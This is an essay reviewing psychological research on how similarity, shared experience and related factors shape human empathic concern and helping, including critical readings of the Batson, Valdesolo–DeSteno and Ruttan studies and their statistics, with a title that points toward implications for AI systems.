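# How similarity, shared experience, closeness and group membership shape human empathy, and what this suggests about how AI systems would treat people

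## What is empathy, and how do psychologists measure it?

Empathy is the ability and tendency to share and understand what another being feels. In everyday speech the word also covers the concern that often follows. People do not empathise equally with everyone. Most observers will feel differently about the same broken leg depending on whether the victim is a brother, a neighbour, a fan of the rival team or a dog. Psychologists have spent decades trying to work out which differences between victims matter, such as similarity to the observer, familiarity or group membership. The answer also bears on how AI systems might treat people, since applying the human pattern to a machine requires knowing what produces it in humans.

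In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson describes a 2005 study he published with three colleagues. Undergraduate women read a draft newspaper article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" with exercises after a badly broken leg. The injury was always the same, but depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student at their own university, a 3-year-old child, a 5-year-old dog or a 4-month-old puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. The readers felt the least concern for the student, even though they rated her as most similar to themselves.

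Batson takes this as evidence that concern for strangers grows out of parental care rather than likeness to oneself. The scores fit that reading only roughly, since the puppy scored below the grown dog, and a small child and a student differ in more than their likeness to the participant. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people simply feel for those who resemble them.

### Four components

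Kayla's readers might have winced, imagined her frustration, wished her well or wanted to stop reading. Psychologists treat these as separate things.

Experience sharing means feeling something like what another person feels, as when someone flinches at another's pain. Perspective taking means imagining the other person's situation, thoughts or feelings. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, call the reasoning involved "mentalizing". Batson distinguishes imagining how the other person feels from imagining how one would feel in their place. The latter can help when little information is available, but people may get so caught up in their own imagined reaction that they lose sight of the person in need.

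Empathic concern is warmth, sympathy or compassion directed at another person's welfare. Personal distress is the observer's own discomfort at another's suffering. This distress often makes the observer want to disengage, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025).

Researchers use the word "empathy" differently, and some of their disputes are partly about words. Singer reserves "empathy" for feeling with another person and calls concern for them "compassion", while Batson often uses "empathy" for the concern. When the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that empathy depends on identifying with the other, Batson replied that he and de Waal were probably talking about different phenomena.

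A person can have one component of empathy without the others. A torturer needs to know what his victim feels, and may know it very well. Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2013), in *How We Know It Hurts*, similarly note that understanding suffering is as useful to interrogators as it is to social workers. People with psychopathy can often tell what others feel without sharing it, as Zaki and Ochsner report, and people who say they exploit others for personal gain read them more accurately than average. Concern can also arise when there is no feeling to share, as in Batson's example of an unconscious accident victim. A witness who feels sick at the sight of a crash may hurry past it or, as Decety (2025) notes in *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, may stop and help only to end the discomfort.

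Training studies support this. Singer describes one in which volunteers practised sharing others' feelings and then practised compassion, watching distressing videos along the way. The first practice made them feel worse, but the compassion practice returned their negative feelings to their starting level and increased their positive ones.

Outside the laboratory, the components of empathy usually occur together. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of daily life in which perspective taking, concern and the catching of emotions occurred alone only 5 per cent of the time. An experimenter who tries to evoke one will therefore probably evoke the others too.

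### How large is an effect?

Researchers usually express the size of a result as d or r. To get d, they divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. In the Kayla study, average concern was 5.42 for the child and 4.25 for the student, a difference of 1.17 points. A difference of that size means more if readers of the same article gave similar scores. Batson's summary doesn't give the standard deviation, but if it was 1.3 points, then d = 1.17 / 1.3 = 0.9. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average reader of the child version would have felt more concern than about 82 per cent of those who read about the student. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

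A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other. In *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, questionnaire scores for personal distress and empathic concern correlated at r = .33 among 259 people, which means they shared about 11 per cent of their variation. People prone to distress were somewhat more prone to concern, with plenty of exceptions. Values of r and d can be converted into each other, and for two groups of equal size, a d of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about .41.

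### Four kinds of measure

The easiest way to measure empathy is to ask people about themselves. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used questionnaire, has separate scales for the components of empathy. *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* gives "I tend to lose control during emergencies" as an item for distress and "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen" as one for concern.

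Self-ratings of empathy are a poor guide to skill. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. People's ratings of their own perspective taking accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how well they read others (r of roughly .1). Sunahara and colleagues, with 2,376 participants, found little sign that self-ratings were linked to either accuracy or the sharing of feelings. The evidence on feelings is more mixed. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports a correlation of .31 between a questionnaire and a task for the emotional side of empathy, compared with −.06 for the cognitive side.

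This is less of a problem for experiments like Batson's than it may seem. Sunahara and colleagues point out that people who describe themselves in general draw on beliefs about what they are like, whereas people who report a present emotion can draw on the experience itself. "How much concern do you feel for Kayla?" is a question about a present emotion. However, readers may still report the feeling they think a decent person would have.

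Bodily measures avoid that problem. Experimenters record heart rate, sweating or tiny movements of the facial muscles, which are hard to fake but also hard to interpret. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* cautions that these signals reflect particular mechanisms of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and sweat glands, and that it is hard to justify treating them as evidence of empathy without also asking people what they felt. A pulse can quicken from concern, fear or pleasure at a rival's injury. The signals still provide some information. Zaki and Ochsner cite a 1975 experiment in which the people with the strongest bodily reactions to another's distress were also the most willing to make sacrifices to help. However, those reactions could not show whether they wanted to end the other person's suffering or their own.

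Brain imaging seemed to offer a better way to measure empathy. Early studies scanned people while they felt pain and again while they knew or saw that someone else was in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active both times, and many researchers concluded that observers literally share the pain.

That inference has turned out to be weak. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, note that these regions are among the most frequently active across more than 3,500 imaging studies of every kind of task, so activity there need not mean pain. They applied heat to volunteers' arms and feet, showed them pictures of injured hands and feet, and looked for fine-grained patterns of activity across the whole brain. One pattern distinguished strong from weak pain in the volunteer's own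 body every time but did no better than chance on pain in the pictures, and another pattern did the reverse.

*Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) tested the own-pain pattern on three other sets of scans. In two of them, the pattern did distinguish painful pictures from harmless ones, mainly among people who say they feel pain when they see others in pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) reports that as many as a quarter of people say this, and that their brain patterns for their own pain and another person's were harder to tell apart. Perhaps only a minority of people literally share others' pain.

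Even a scanner that could detect shared pain perfectly would not detect concern. Bruneau and colleagues, who scanned 41 people as they read stories about misfortune, describe the brain response as only the first step, which could lead to help, exploitation or even delight. A weaker brain response to an outsider's pain therefore does not by itself show that people care less about outsiders, let alone that they would do less for them.

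To test whether people will help at their own expense, researchers let them give up money or credits to reduce another person's pain. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015), participants started with £20 and made 20 decisions. Each time they could keep up to £1, but the more they kept, the stronger the electric shock to a person they had met earlier. They then watched that person's reaction on video. (The videos were prerecorded, and the victim was working with the experimenters.) Participants could leave at any time without losing their hourly pay, so those who only wanted relief from the distressing sight had an easy way out. On average, participants kept £12.71. *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer-grained version in which participants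 receive six credits on each trial, and each credit they give up lowers the next painful stimulus by one point on a ten-point scale.

FeldmanHall and colleagues found that the money people gave up correlated with their questionnaire scores for empathic concern (r = .53) and hardly at all with those for personal distress (r = .16). They conclude that concern, not distress, drives costly help. But the sample was only 17 people, so by a standard calculation the true value of the first correlation could lie anywhere from about .07 to .81, and that of the second from about −.35 to .59. Those ranges overlap too much to establish that concern matters more. Participants who felt more distressed after one shock also tended to choose a weaker one next, so distress in the moment apparently predicted help, even if a general tendency to become distressed may not.

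Games that test whether people will give up something of their own to help others come closest to measuring what most people want to know, but they don't show why people help. People may act out of concern or duty, to relieve their own distress, or to look good. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a review of the available instruments, also describes the link between behavioural tasks like these and real-world settings as unknown.

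### Causes that come bundled together

The main difficulty in studying what shapes empathy is that the possible influences nearly always occur together in ordinary life, and better instruments would not change this. Suppose a man gives up his holiday to nurse an injured brother and sends an injured colleague a card. The brother is kin, but he also resembles the man, has known him for decades, belongs to the same family, town and perhaps religion, and has a claim on him that the colleague lacks. Any of these could explain the difference. Decety adds that the overlap may be more than coincidence, because close relatives are more alike in attitudes, values and personality, and people seem to use similarity, familiarity and proximity as cues to who their relatives are.

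In an exchange with Batson, de Waal suggested that Swedes gave generously after the Indian Ocean tsunami because so many Swedes had been in the region, which made it easier to identify with the victims. That may be right, but Swedish donors may also have known someone who was there, felt a duty to compatriots, or seen more of the disaster on the news.

Statistics can sometimes separate the effects of two things that usually occur together. Across the 96 stories that Bruneau and colleagues used, physical pain and emotional suffering tended to rise together (r = .43). But enough stories broke this pattern, such as a burnt hand with little grief or a terminal diagnosis with little immediate pain, that the researchers could link each to different brain regions. This method works only when such exceptions exist and researchers have measured the relevant variables.

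An experiment is safer because the researcher creates the exceptions, randomly assigning people to read or see versions that differ in one feature. Decety describes a study in Beijing in which Christian and atheist participants, all Han Chinese, looked at Han Chinese faces in pain. Only a symbol on a necklace marked each face as Christian or atheist. The viewers' brain response, about a fifth of a second after the face appeared, was larger when viewer and face were both Christian or both atheist. Ethnic appearance cannot explain this difference. But a religious symbol also suggests shared values, so the study cannot separate the effect of likeness from that of group membership. For this reason, some experimenters divide people by meaningless labels instead.

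The Kayla study has the same limit. It compared similarity with the need for care and found that the need for care mattered more, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. But the study does not rule out that similarity matters when two victims are equally young and helpless.

Researchers can invent a label or a set of opinions for an experiment, but they cannot assign anyone a brother or 20 years of friendship. Studies of kinship and closeness therefore mostly have to compare relationships that people already have, or ask participants to imagine relationships, which leaves more room for other explanations of the results.

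## Do people feel more for those who resemble them?

Psychologists have studied perceived similarity for decades, and most think it affects empathy. *Testing the impact of interpersonal regulatory fit on empathy, helping intentions* (2022) starts from the claim that people feel more, and help more, when they see themselves as similar to someone in distress. For example, people give more to victims of natural disasters who share their nationality, and those who have lost a parent or a pet report more empathy for someone describing the same loss. Participants in these studies often knew of only one thing they shared with the victim, so the argument is that this similarity must explain at least part of the difference.

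That inference is premature. Similarity has not yet been shown to have any effect by itself, because experiments that vary it have usually varied something else too. People who share a nationality also belong to the same group, and someone who has lost a parent knows what that loss is like. We may also like a person who shares our politics because we think her views are right.

People may feel more for those who resemble them, for at least two reasons. In his exchange with Batson, de Waal calls identification the "portal" to empathy, because it makes another's situation partly our own, and he says we identify more easily with some people than with others. The second reason is evolutionary. Since helping uses up the helper's resources, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2011), in *Synchrony and the Social Tuning of Compassion*, suggest that compassion should be strongest toward people who are likely to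 help in return, and that people use similarity as a rough guide to who will.

### The early experiments

The psychologist Ezra Stotland studied identification in the laboratory in the 1960s. In his best-known experiment, students watched a man whose hand was in a machine that they believed was applying painful heat. Stotland told some of them to watch the man's movements closely, and others to imagine how he felt or how they would feel in his place. Those who imagined had stronger physical reactions, with sweatier palms or narrower blood vessels in their fingers. This suggests that perspective taking can change how an observer's body responds. But Stotland varied the instructions, not the man, so the experiment bears on similarity only if people find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of someone like them.

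Dennis Krebs tested whether people feel more for those who resemble them in *Empathy and Altruism*, the 1975 experiment that Zaki and Ochsner cite for the link between bodily reactions and sacrifice. Sixty participants watched another person play roulette while Krebs recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and blood flow. Half believed the player won money or received an electric shock depending on where the ball landed, and the rest believed he was only performing a task. Krebs also told half the participants that the player resembled them in personality and values, and the other half that he did not.

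Participants reacted more when they thought the player was feeling pleasure and pain. Those who thought he was like them tended to react the most, and they also said they identified with him more and felt worse while he waited for a shock. At the end, Krebs tested whether participants would make a sacrifice for the player by having them choose between helping themselves and leaving him worse off, or helping him and leaving themselves worse off.

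This is decent evidence that believing someone to be similar can heighten a bodily response. It is less clear what the response meant, as with bodily measures generally. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* (Salles, Fadel and Mograbi, 2023) cites both Krebs and Stotland as evidence that similarity raises the kind of arousal that accompanies personal distress. The description of the player is also a problem, because a participant who hears that the player shares his values learns both that the player is like him and that the player has values the participant considers good.

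### Would you take Elaine's place?

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and four colleagues tested whether people help in order to benefit the victim or to end their own discomfort. To raise concern in half of their participants, they used similarity, relying on earlier work by Stotland and Krebs.

Forty-four female students watched "Elaine" do a task while apparently receiving electric shocks at random intervals. They believed they were watching her on closed-circuit television, but the footage was a recording and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She appeared to find even the early shocks very unpleasant, and told an assistant about a childhood riding accident in which she had landed on an electric fence. The assistant then suggested that the observer might be willing to trade places with Elaine.

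Before this, each woman had seen Elaine's answers to a questionnaire on values and interests, which either closely matched her own or clashed with them. The experimenters also varied how hard it was to leave. Some women had agreed to watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, so they could refuse to help and leave. Others would have to watch all ten if they refused. The numbers who volunteered to take the remaining shocks were as follows.

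| | Dissimilar Elaine | Similar Elaine |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Difficult escape | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Someone who only wants relief from a distressing sight should help when she has to keep watching and leave when she can. The women who saw the dissimilar Elaine behaved roughly like that. Those who saw the similar Elaine mostly helped whether or not they could leave, as one would expect if they cared what happened to her.

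Each group had only 11 women, so the percentages are rough. By a standard calculation, the true rate behind the 18 per cent could be from about 2 to 52 per cent, and the rate behind the 91 per cent from about 59 to nearly 100. Those ranges do not overlap, so the questionnaire almost certainly made a difference when escape was easy. When escape was difficult, the gap between 64 and 82 per cent is only two women and could easily be chance.

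So the manipulation worked, but it is much less clear that similarity itself was the reason. The women may have liked and respected Elaine because she shared their values, or disapproved of her because she didn't. The study also had no group that learned nothing about Elaine, so we can't tell whether the similar answers drew people towards her or the dissimilar answers put them off.

In a second experiment in the same article, every participant saw the same Elaine, so likeness did not vary. The researchers gave 48 women a placebo and described its supposed side effects. Some expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they would attribute any tenderness to the pill and interpret the rest of their reaction to Elaine as distress. Others expected it to make them uneasy, so they would attribute any uneasiness to the pill and interpret the rest as concern. When escape was easy, 33 per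 cent of the first group and 83 per cent of the second offered to trade places with her. That difference is close to the effect of the questionnaire, so similarity may be one way to produce concern, but it is evidently not the only one.

### Likeness against the need for care

Batson later rejected similarity as an explanation. In 2005 he, David Lishner and two other colleagues published two experiments that tested it against nurturance, the impulse to care for the young and vulnerable. Neither experiment supported similarity. In the second, the Kayla study, readers felt less for the student than for the child, the dog or the puppy.

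The student did not receive the most concern, even though the women rated her as more similar to themselves than the child and far more similar than either animal. This suggests that likeness was not the main source of concern. Batson's preferred explanation is parental care, which can also explain concern for the animals because humans extend it to other people's children and to pets. Among the child and the two animals, the child was the most similar and also received the most concern. Likeness may therefore still matter among victims who are all vulnerable, though the differences among those three could well be noise.

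The student may also have seemed to need less. She had the same injury as the others, but an adult understands why the exercises hurt and can ask for help. Lishner, Batson and Huss (2011) propose in *Tenderness and Sympathy* that a person's current trouble evokes sympathy, whereas vulnerability evokes tenderness, even when nothing is wrong. Batson counts both feelings as empathic concern. A child could therefore score higher than a student because she evokes more tenderness, while sympathy for the broken leg stays much the same.

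De Waal accepted that parental care makes sense as the origin of empathy, but he argued that if an instinct for looking after one's own young spread to unrelated adults, the spread must have brought some advantage. Batson replied that it could have happened as long as there was no strong selection against it. He also cited the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy on early humans, who seem to have shared the care and feeding of one another's children.

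In a related study, Lishner and colleagues (2008) reported that people felt more concern for an adult in need if the adult's face had infant-like features, such as large eyes and round cheeks. *Failure to Replicate the Infant-like Characteristics Effect on Empathic Concern* (Blankenship, Bullock and colleagues, 2021), which Lishner co-authored, describes three direct replications, run online, that found little sign of the effect. McDowell's thesis, *Infant-Like Characteristics and Gender on Perception and Empathic Concern*, reports no effect for either male or female faces.

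How much this weakens the nurturance account is debatable. McDowell's participants did not see the people with infant-like faces as more childlike or less competent, so the pictures may not have suggested vulnerability. A round-faced adult is also very different from an injured three-year-old. The Kayla result still stands, but it comes from a single experiment with undergraduate women, and the closest follow-up work has not strengthened it.

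### Valuing the other person

Although nurturance explains why people would feel more concern for a child than for a student, it does not explain why they would feel more for one Elaine than another, since both were students with the same fear of shocks. To explain that difference, Batson relies on a broader principle that people feel concern when they see that someone is in need and they value that person's welfare for its own sake. Parental feeling leads people to value someone's welfare in this way, and approving of someone's character could do so too.

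In *An additional antecedent of empathic concern* (2007), Batson, Eklund and colleagues tested whether people feel more concern for someone in need when they value that person more. In one experiment, they varied both how much participants valued the person and whether participants took that person's perspective. Each independently raised concern, and greater concern led to more help. In the other experiment, they varied only how much participants valued the person. Participants who valued the person more also took that person's perspective more without being told to, and this accounted for part of the rise in their concern.

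This could explain the older results as an indirect effect of similarity. People who learn that a stranger shares their values may come to value the stranger's welfare, then imagine the stranger's feelings and become concerned. Learning that the stranger is kind could lead to concern in the same way, whether or not the observer is kind too.

More recent work suggests that disapproval may explain much of why people feel less empathy for those unlike them. *Materialistic Tendencies Lead to Less Empathy from Others* (2025) reports four studies in which people felt less empathy for someone described as materialistic. The second study included two control groups and found that describing someone as materialistic reduced empathy for them, while describing someone as unmaterialistic did not increase it. Social class did not explain the result. Observers saw the materialistic person as less moral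 and less warm, and these judgements statistically accounted for the whole effect.

None of the four studies varied similarity, so they cannot show what happened with Elaine. But they make it plausible that nine of the 11 women declined to help the dissimilar Elaine because her answers had put them off. If so, the dislike had limits, because most women still offered to take her shocks when they would otherwise have had to keep watching.

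### Tapping in time

A better test of similarity would make a stranger seem similar without conveying anything good or bad about him. Valdesolo and DeSteno came close by having people tap their fingers.

Each of the 69 participants sat opposite a partner who seemed to be another participant but was working with the experimenters. Both tapped along to tones in headphones for three minutes, in time with each other in one condition and to different beats in the other. The participant then rated how similar in personality the partner seemed and how likeable he was. Next, the participant watched on a linked computer screen as a third person divided up the work. He gave himself a ten-minute task and left the partner with 45 minutes of tedious problems, although he could have used a fair randomiser. Finally, the participant could leave or stay to do some of the partner's work, and the partner would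 never know who had helped.

Participants who had tapped in time with the partner rated him as more similar to themselves (3.83 against 3.03 on a seven-point scale) and felt more compassion for him (4.67 against 3.88) than those who had tapped out of time. Seventeen of the 35 who tapped in time stayed to help, compared with six of the 34 who did not. Including those who didn't help, the first group spent an average of 407 seconds helping and the second spent 93. Tapping in time also made participants like the partner more. Perceived similarity predicted compassion, but liking predicted neither compassion nor helping.

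That is the best evidence so far that feeling similar to someone can raise concern for them, even without flattering information about them. Earlier research had found that people who feel compassion come to see others as more like themselves, but these participants rated similarity before anyone treated the partner unfairly, so pity for him cannot have produced the ratings.

Still, similarity is probably not the whole explanation. The published statistics imply that synchrony changed perceived similarity by a d of about 0.55 and compassion by about 1.0. If tapping affected compassion only by making the partner seem similar, the effect on compassion should not be larger than the effect on similarity. Valdesolo and DeSteno acknowledge that synchrony had a separate effect on compassion, but suggest that their one question about personality may have missed other ways in which the partner seemed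 similar. The partner also knew when he was meant to match the participant's taps, and he could have been friendlier without meaning to be. I would like to see the experiment repeated with a partner who did not know the condition.

### Can someone be too similar?

Greater similarity might also make another person's suffering harder to bear. Salles and colleagues argue that moderate similarity produces concern, while high similarity produces both concern and personal distress. They showed 87 students real footage of a weightlifter breaking his arm at the Rio Olympics. Beforehand, one group watched a nine-minute film about his training, a second watched the same film edited so that he appeared to come from their own country, and a third saw only Olympic trivia and knew him as "Competitor 47".

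The three groups did differ in how similar they felt to him. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.34 for the anonymous competitor, 2.55 for the foreign athlete and 3.55 for the compatriot. But more than similarity changed from one group to the next. The foreign athlete differed from the anonymous competitor mainly in that the students had got to know him, and the compatriot differed from the foreign athlete in belonging to their national group.

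Self-reported concern rose by 1.79 points for the foreign athlete and by 0.07 for the anonymous one. The increase for the compatriot was 1.28, which did not differ significantly from either. Students also looked longer at the faces of the two athletes they had been introduced to, and those who watched the compatriot showed more sadness in their own faces than those who watched the anonymous one. These results support the modest conclusion that people are more concerned about an injured man when they know something about him.

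The evidence for distress is much weaker. Salles and colleagues used disgust and aversion as signs of distress, but the students' own reports of these did not differ between the groups. The claim about distress therefore depends on facial expressions of disgust. Students who watched the foreign athlete showed fewer of these than students who watched the anonymous one, and students who watched the compatriot did not differ significantly from either group. Salles and colleagues take this to mean that the compatriot caused as much distress as the anonymous athlete. But failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are equal, and the compatriot's viewers were, if anything, closer to the foreign athlete's viewers. The pupils of the compatriot's viewers did widen more than those of the anonymous athlete's viewers, which suggests stronger arousal but, as with Krebs's recordings, does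 not show what kind of arousal it was.

The idea could still be right. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who commented on Batson's essay, reports that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place typically feel a version of whatever the victim feels. When that feeling is unpleasant, it leads them to help only if they have no easier way to get rid of it. Imagining how the victim feels produces a purer concern. If people put themselves more readily in the place of someone like them, similarity should increase experience sharing and distress at least as much as concern. No experiment described here has tested that whole sequence.

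### Which kinds of similarity matter?

In the Elaine study, at least, shared values have the strongest effect on help, but this effect also has the least to do with similarity itself. Most of it could come from approving of people whose values seem right or disliking people whose values seem wrong. Whether the cause is similarity or approval may not matter much for predicting whom people will help, because people generally approve of their own values, but it matters a great deal for predicting the behavior of an observer that evaluates others differently.

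Likeness in age or species doesn't predict concern well when the less similar victim is more vulnerable, as Kayla's case shows. Moving in time with someone seems to increase concern, though the evidence is one moderately sized experiment. Similar circumstances may also matter. In *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* (2023), people reported more concern for characters in stories when they rated the situation as more similar to their own. They also reported slightly more concern after imagining themselves helping (3.27 against 3.03). However, participants made the similarity ratings themselves, and those already moved by a story may have found it more familiar. Having lived through the same trouble differs from these kinds of similarity because it also gives a person knowledge of that trouble.

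I think perceived similarity probably raises concern somewhat, mostly by leading people to value the other person, and that its effect on experience sharing and distress is plausible but poorly tested. A convincing test would need a resemblance that participants regard as neither good nor bad, such as preferring baths to showers, and a comparison group that learns nothing about the victim. It would also need to measure concern and distress separately and let participants leave easily if they would rather not help.

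## Does having suffered the same thing make people more compassionate?

People often comfort someone by saying "I've been there too." The psychologist Jacob Israelashvili, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that about 80 per cent of 400 Americans predicted that people would understand another person's emotions more accurately if they had been through something similar.

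Shared experience might make someone feel more concern for another person, understand them better, or judge them more kindly. Researchers who have measured these effects separately have found different results for each.

### Concern and understanding

In *Giving birth to empathy*, Hodges, Kiel and colleagues (2010) showed 60 women videotapes of new mothers. Twenty had never had a child, 20 were pregnant with their first and 20 had just given birth to their first. Viewers whose own experience was closer to the new mothers' expressed more concern for them, and the mothers who later saw the viewers' responses felt more empathy from these women. But the viewers with closer experience were no better at working out what the mothers had thought and felt. Those who were new mothers themselves projected their own experiences onto the women on the tape.

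A comparison between two groups of 20 can reliably detect only a very large difference (a d of about 0.9), so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage in accuracy. The finding about concern fits with an experiment cited in the EEG study *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*. People listened to a rape victim talking to her therapist, and those who had experienced abuse themselves felt more empathy for her. As with kinship, researchers cannot assign such experiences, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

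Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, expected people to judge a speaker's emotions more accurately if they had been through something similar. They tested this in four studies with about 800 Americans. Participants watched videos of women describing something bad that had really happened to them, such as a parent's illness or signs that a partner was cheating. Participants rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and said how familiar the experience was to them. The speakers had rated their own emotions on the same scales, so the researchers could add up how far off each participant's ratings were.

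Participants who were more familiar with an experience were less accurate. The pooled association was −0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.49 to −0.26. If we treat that as a correlation, familiarity and accuracy shared about 14 per cent of their variation. In the first two studies, the association appeared only among participants told to imagine how the speaker felt. In the last two, for which the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, it appeared regardless of the instructions.

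The fourth study also asked participants how they felt after each video. Those who had been through something similar reported more concern and more personal distress. Concern was associated with slightly better accuracy and distress with clearly worse accuracy, so the two associations partly cancelled out. Israelashvili and colleagues suggest that the videos reminded people of their own bad experiences, which drew their attention away from the speaker.

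At least some of the association could arise even if experience made no difference, because some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale. They would report more familiarity and more distress, and they would also give high ratings to emotions the speaker barely felt, which counts as error.

*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding*, a 2022 study of 77 young women, avoids this problem. Participants watched one speaker tell an emotional story and moved a slider to show how she felt from moment to moment. Accuracy was judged by how closely the slider's rises and falls matched those in the speaker's own ratings, regardless of how high it was set. Participants also retold the story, and coders checked their retellings against a list of 66 facts. The 31 women who had had a similar experience tracked the speaker's feelings less accurately than the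 41 who hadn't, and they recalled about three fewer facts.

That is useful support, but it comes from a single story, and both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only one of the women said she had had the same experience as the speaker, and the others had had "a kind of similar" one. Perhaps a partial match misleads people by making them think they know the rest of the story. Still, none of these three papers found the advantage in accuracy that most people expect.

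### Judging people who give up

Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, accept that shared experience often increases concern. They cite a 1996 study by Batson and colleagues in which people who had had acne when younger felt more for an adolescent with acne. But in studies like that one, the sufferer is simply going through the ordeal. Ruttan and colleagues asked how people who got through an ordeal judge someone who fails to cope with the same one.

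The table gives the average ratings from their first four studies. Higher numbers are kinder.

| Person judged | Raters who had never faced it | Raters still facing it | Raters who had got through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed out of an icy plunge (compassion, 1–7) | 4.60 | not tested | 3.54 |
| Too tired to finish a test (competence, 0–100) | 47 | 54 | 42 |
| Sold drugs after failing to find work (compassion, 1–7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
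| Lashed out violently when bullied (compassion, 1–7) | 5.43 | not tested | 4.89 |
| Put up with being bullied (compassion, 1–7) | 5.68 | not tested | 5.98 |

The first study took place at a "polar plunge", where people jump into freezing water. Its 54 participants read about Pat, who wanted to take part but couldn't stand the cold and left. Some, chosen at random, read the story while waiting for their own plunge, and the others read it within a week after plunging. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat (d = 0.65) and more contempt (d = 0.79).

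Perhaps they had simply learned that the plunge is easier than it looks. In the second study, Ruttan and colleagues tested this by having students memorise nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes and then judge an employee who had become too tired to finish the same test. Some students judged him straight away, while still tired, and others a week later. A third group never took the test. Both groups of test-takers knew what it was like, but those who judged the employee a week later rated him as less competent and were less willing to rehire him. Knowing how hard the test was therefore can't explain the difference.

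For the third study, the researchers recruited 227 Americans who were unemployed, had been unemployed in the past, or had never been unemployed. All read about a man who gave up looking for work and began selling drugs. People who had found work again felt the least compassion for him. They also thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other groups did, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the difference in compassion.

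Ruttan and colleagues explain these results with two ideas. One is the hot–cold empathy gap, the tendency of people who are not currently hungry, frightened or in pain to underestimate how strongly such states affect behaviour. People who have got over a divorce can remember that it was awful but can't bring back the feeling, so the divorce seems more manageable than it was. The other idea is that they know they got through it. Together, these make them wonder why someone else can't do the same.

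The second half of this has better evidence than the first. None of the studies compared what people remembered with what they had felt at the time, so none shows that anyone misremembered. People who found work again may have had an easier time than those still looking, so their memories could be accurate. Ruttan and colleagues note that people who have been through an ordeal may be right about what is possible.

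Another problem is that the main statistical tests in the second and third studies compare people who had got through the ordeal with a combined group of people still facing it and people who had never faced it. Those still facing the ordeal were the most forgiving, so they account for much of the difference. The gap between people who had got through it and those who had never faced it is not statistically significant in either study, based on a calculation from the published averages that assumes roughly equal group sizes in the second study. These two studies are much stronger evidence that people are kinder during an ordeal than after it.

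In the fourth study, 323 participants, some of whom had been bullied, read about a bullied teenager. In one version he put up with it. In another he lost control and attacked the bullies and other students nearby, several of whom needed medical attention. Participants who had been bullied felt less compassion than the others for the violent teenager but, if anything, more for the one who put up with it. In a third version the teenager committed the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling, and having been bullied made almost no difference to participants' compassion (4.15 against 4.05). So having been bullied did not make people less tolerant of violence in general.

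Most of these differences are close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the extra compassion for the teenager who endured did not quite reach it. "Failure" was also fairly extreme, since the boy injured bystanders. Someone who was bullied at school and never hurt anyone may condemn him without having forgotten how bullying feels. The formerly bullied still reported some compassion for him, with an average rating of 4.89 out of 7.

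People expect someone who has overcome bullying to be more lenient. In the fifth study, Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers the violent teenager should approach for a lighter punishment, and 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying as a teenager. Participants who had been bullied themselves were just as likely to choose that teacher. The study did not test how real teachers would respond, but it suggests that people in trouble may seek out those who will judge them most harshly. We would learn more about how often this happens from a large preregistered replication than from any of the five studies.

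### Altruism born of suffering

Vollhardt (2009), however, proposes in *Altruism Born of Suffering and Prosocial Behavior Following Adverse Life Events* that suffering can increase the motivation to help other disadvantaged people, including members of out-groups. She and Ervin Staub argue that people who have suffered may become more inclined to take others' perspectives and feel more responsible for their welfare. Psychologists have tended instead to trace kindness to good experiences and to see violence and hardship as causes of further violence.

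According to *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, researchers reported some evidence in 2011 that people who had lived through natural disasters or violence were more likely to help members of out-groups who were suffering in similar ways. The review covers 13 tests of whether past adversity is associated with compassion, and nine found a positive association.

Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, asked 224 Americans about the injuries, bereavements, violence and other hardships they had been through, then let them donate up to $1 of their pay to the Red Cross. People who had suffered more severely described themselves as more compassionate (a standardised association of .36), and people who rated themselves highly compassionate gave about 25 cents more than those who rated themselves low.

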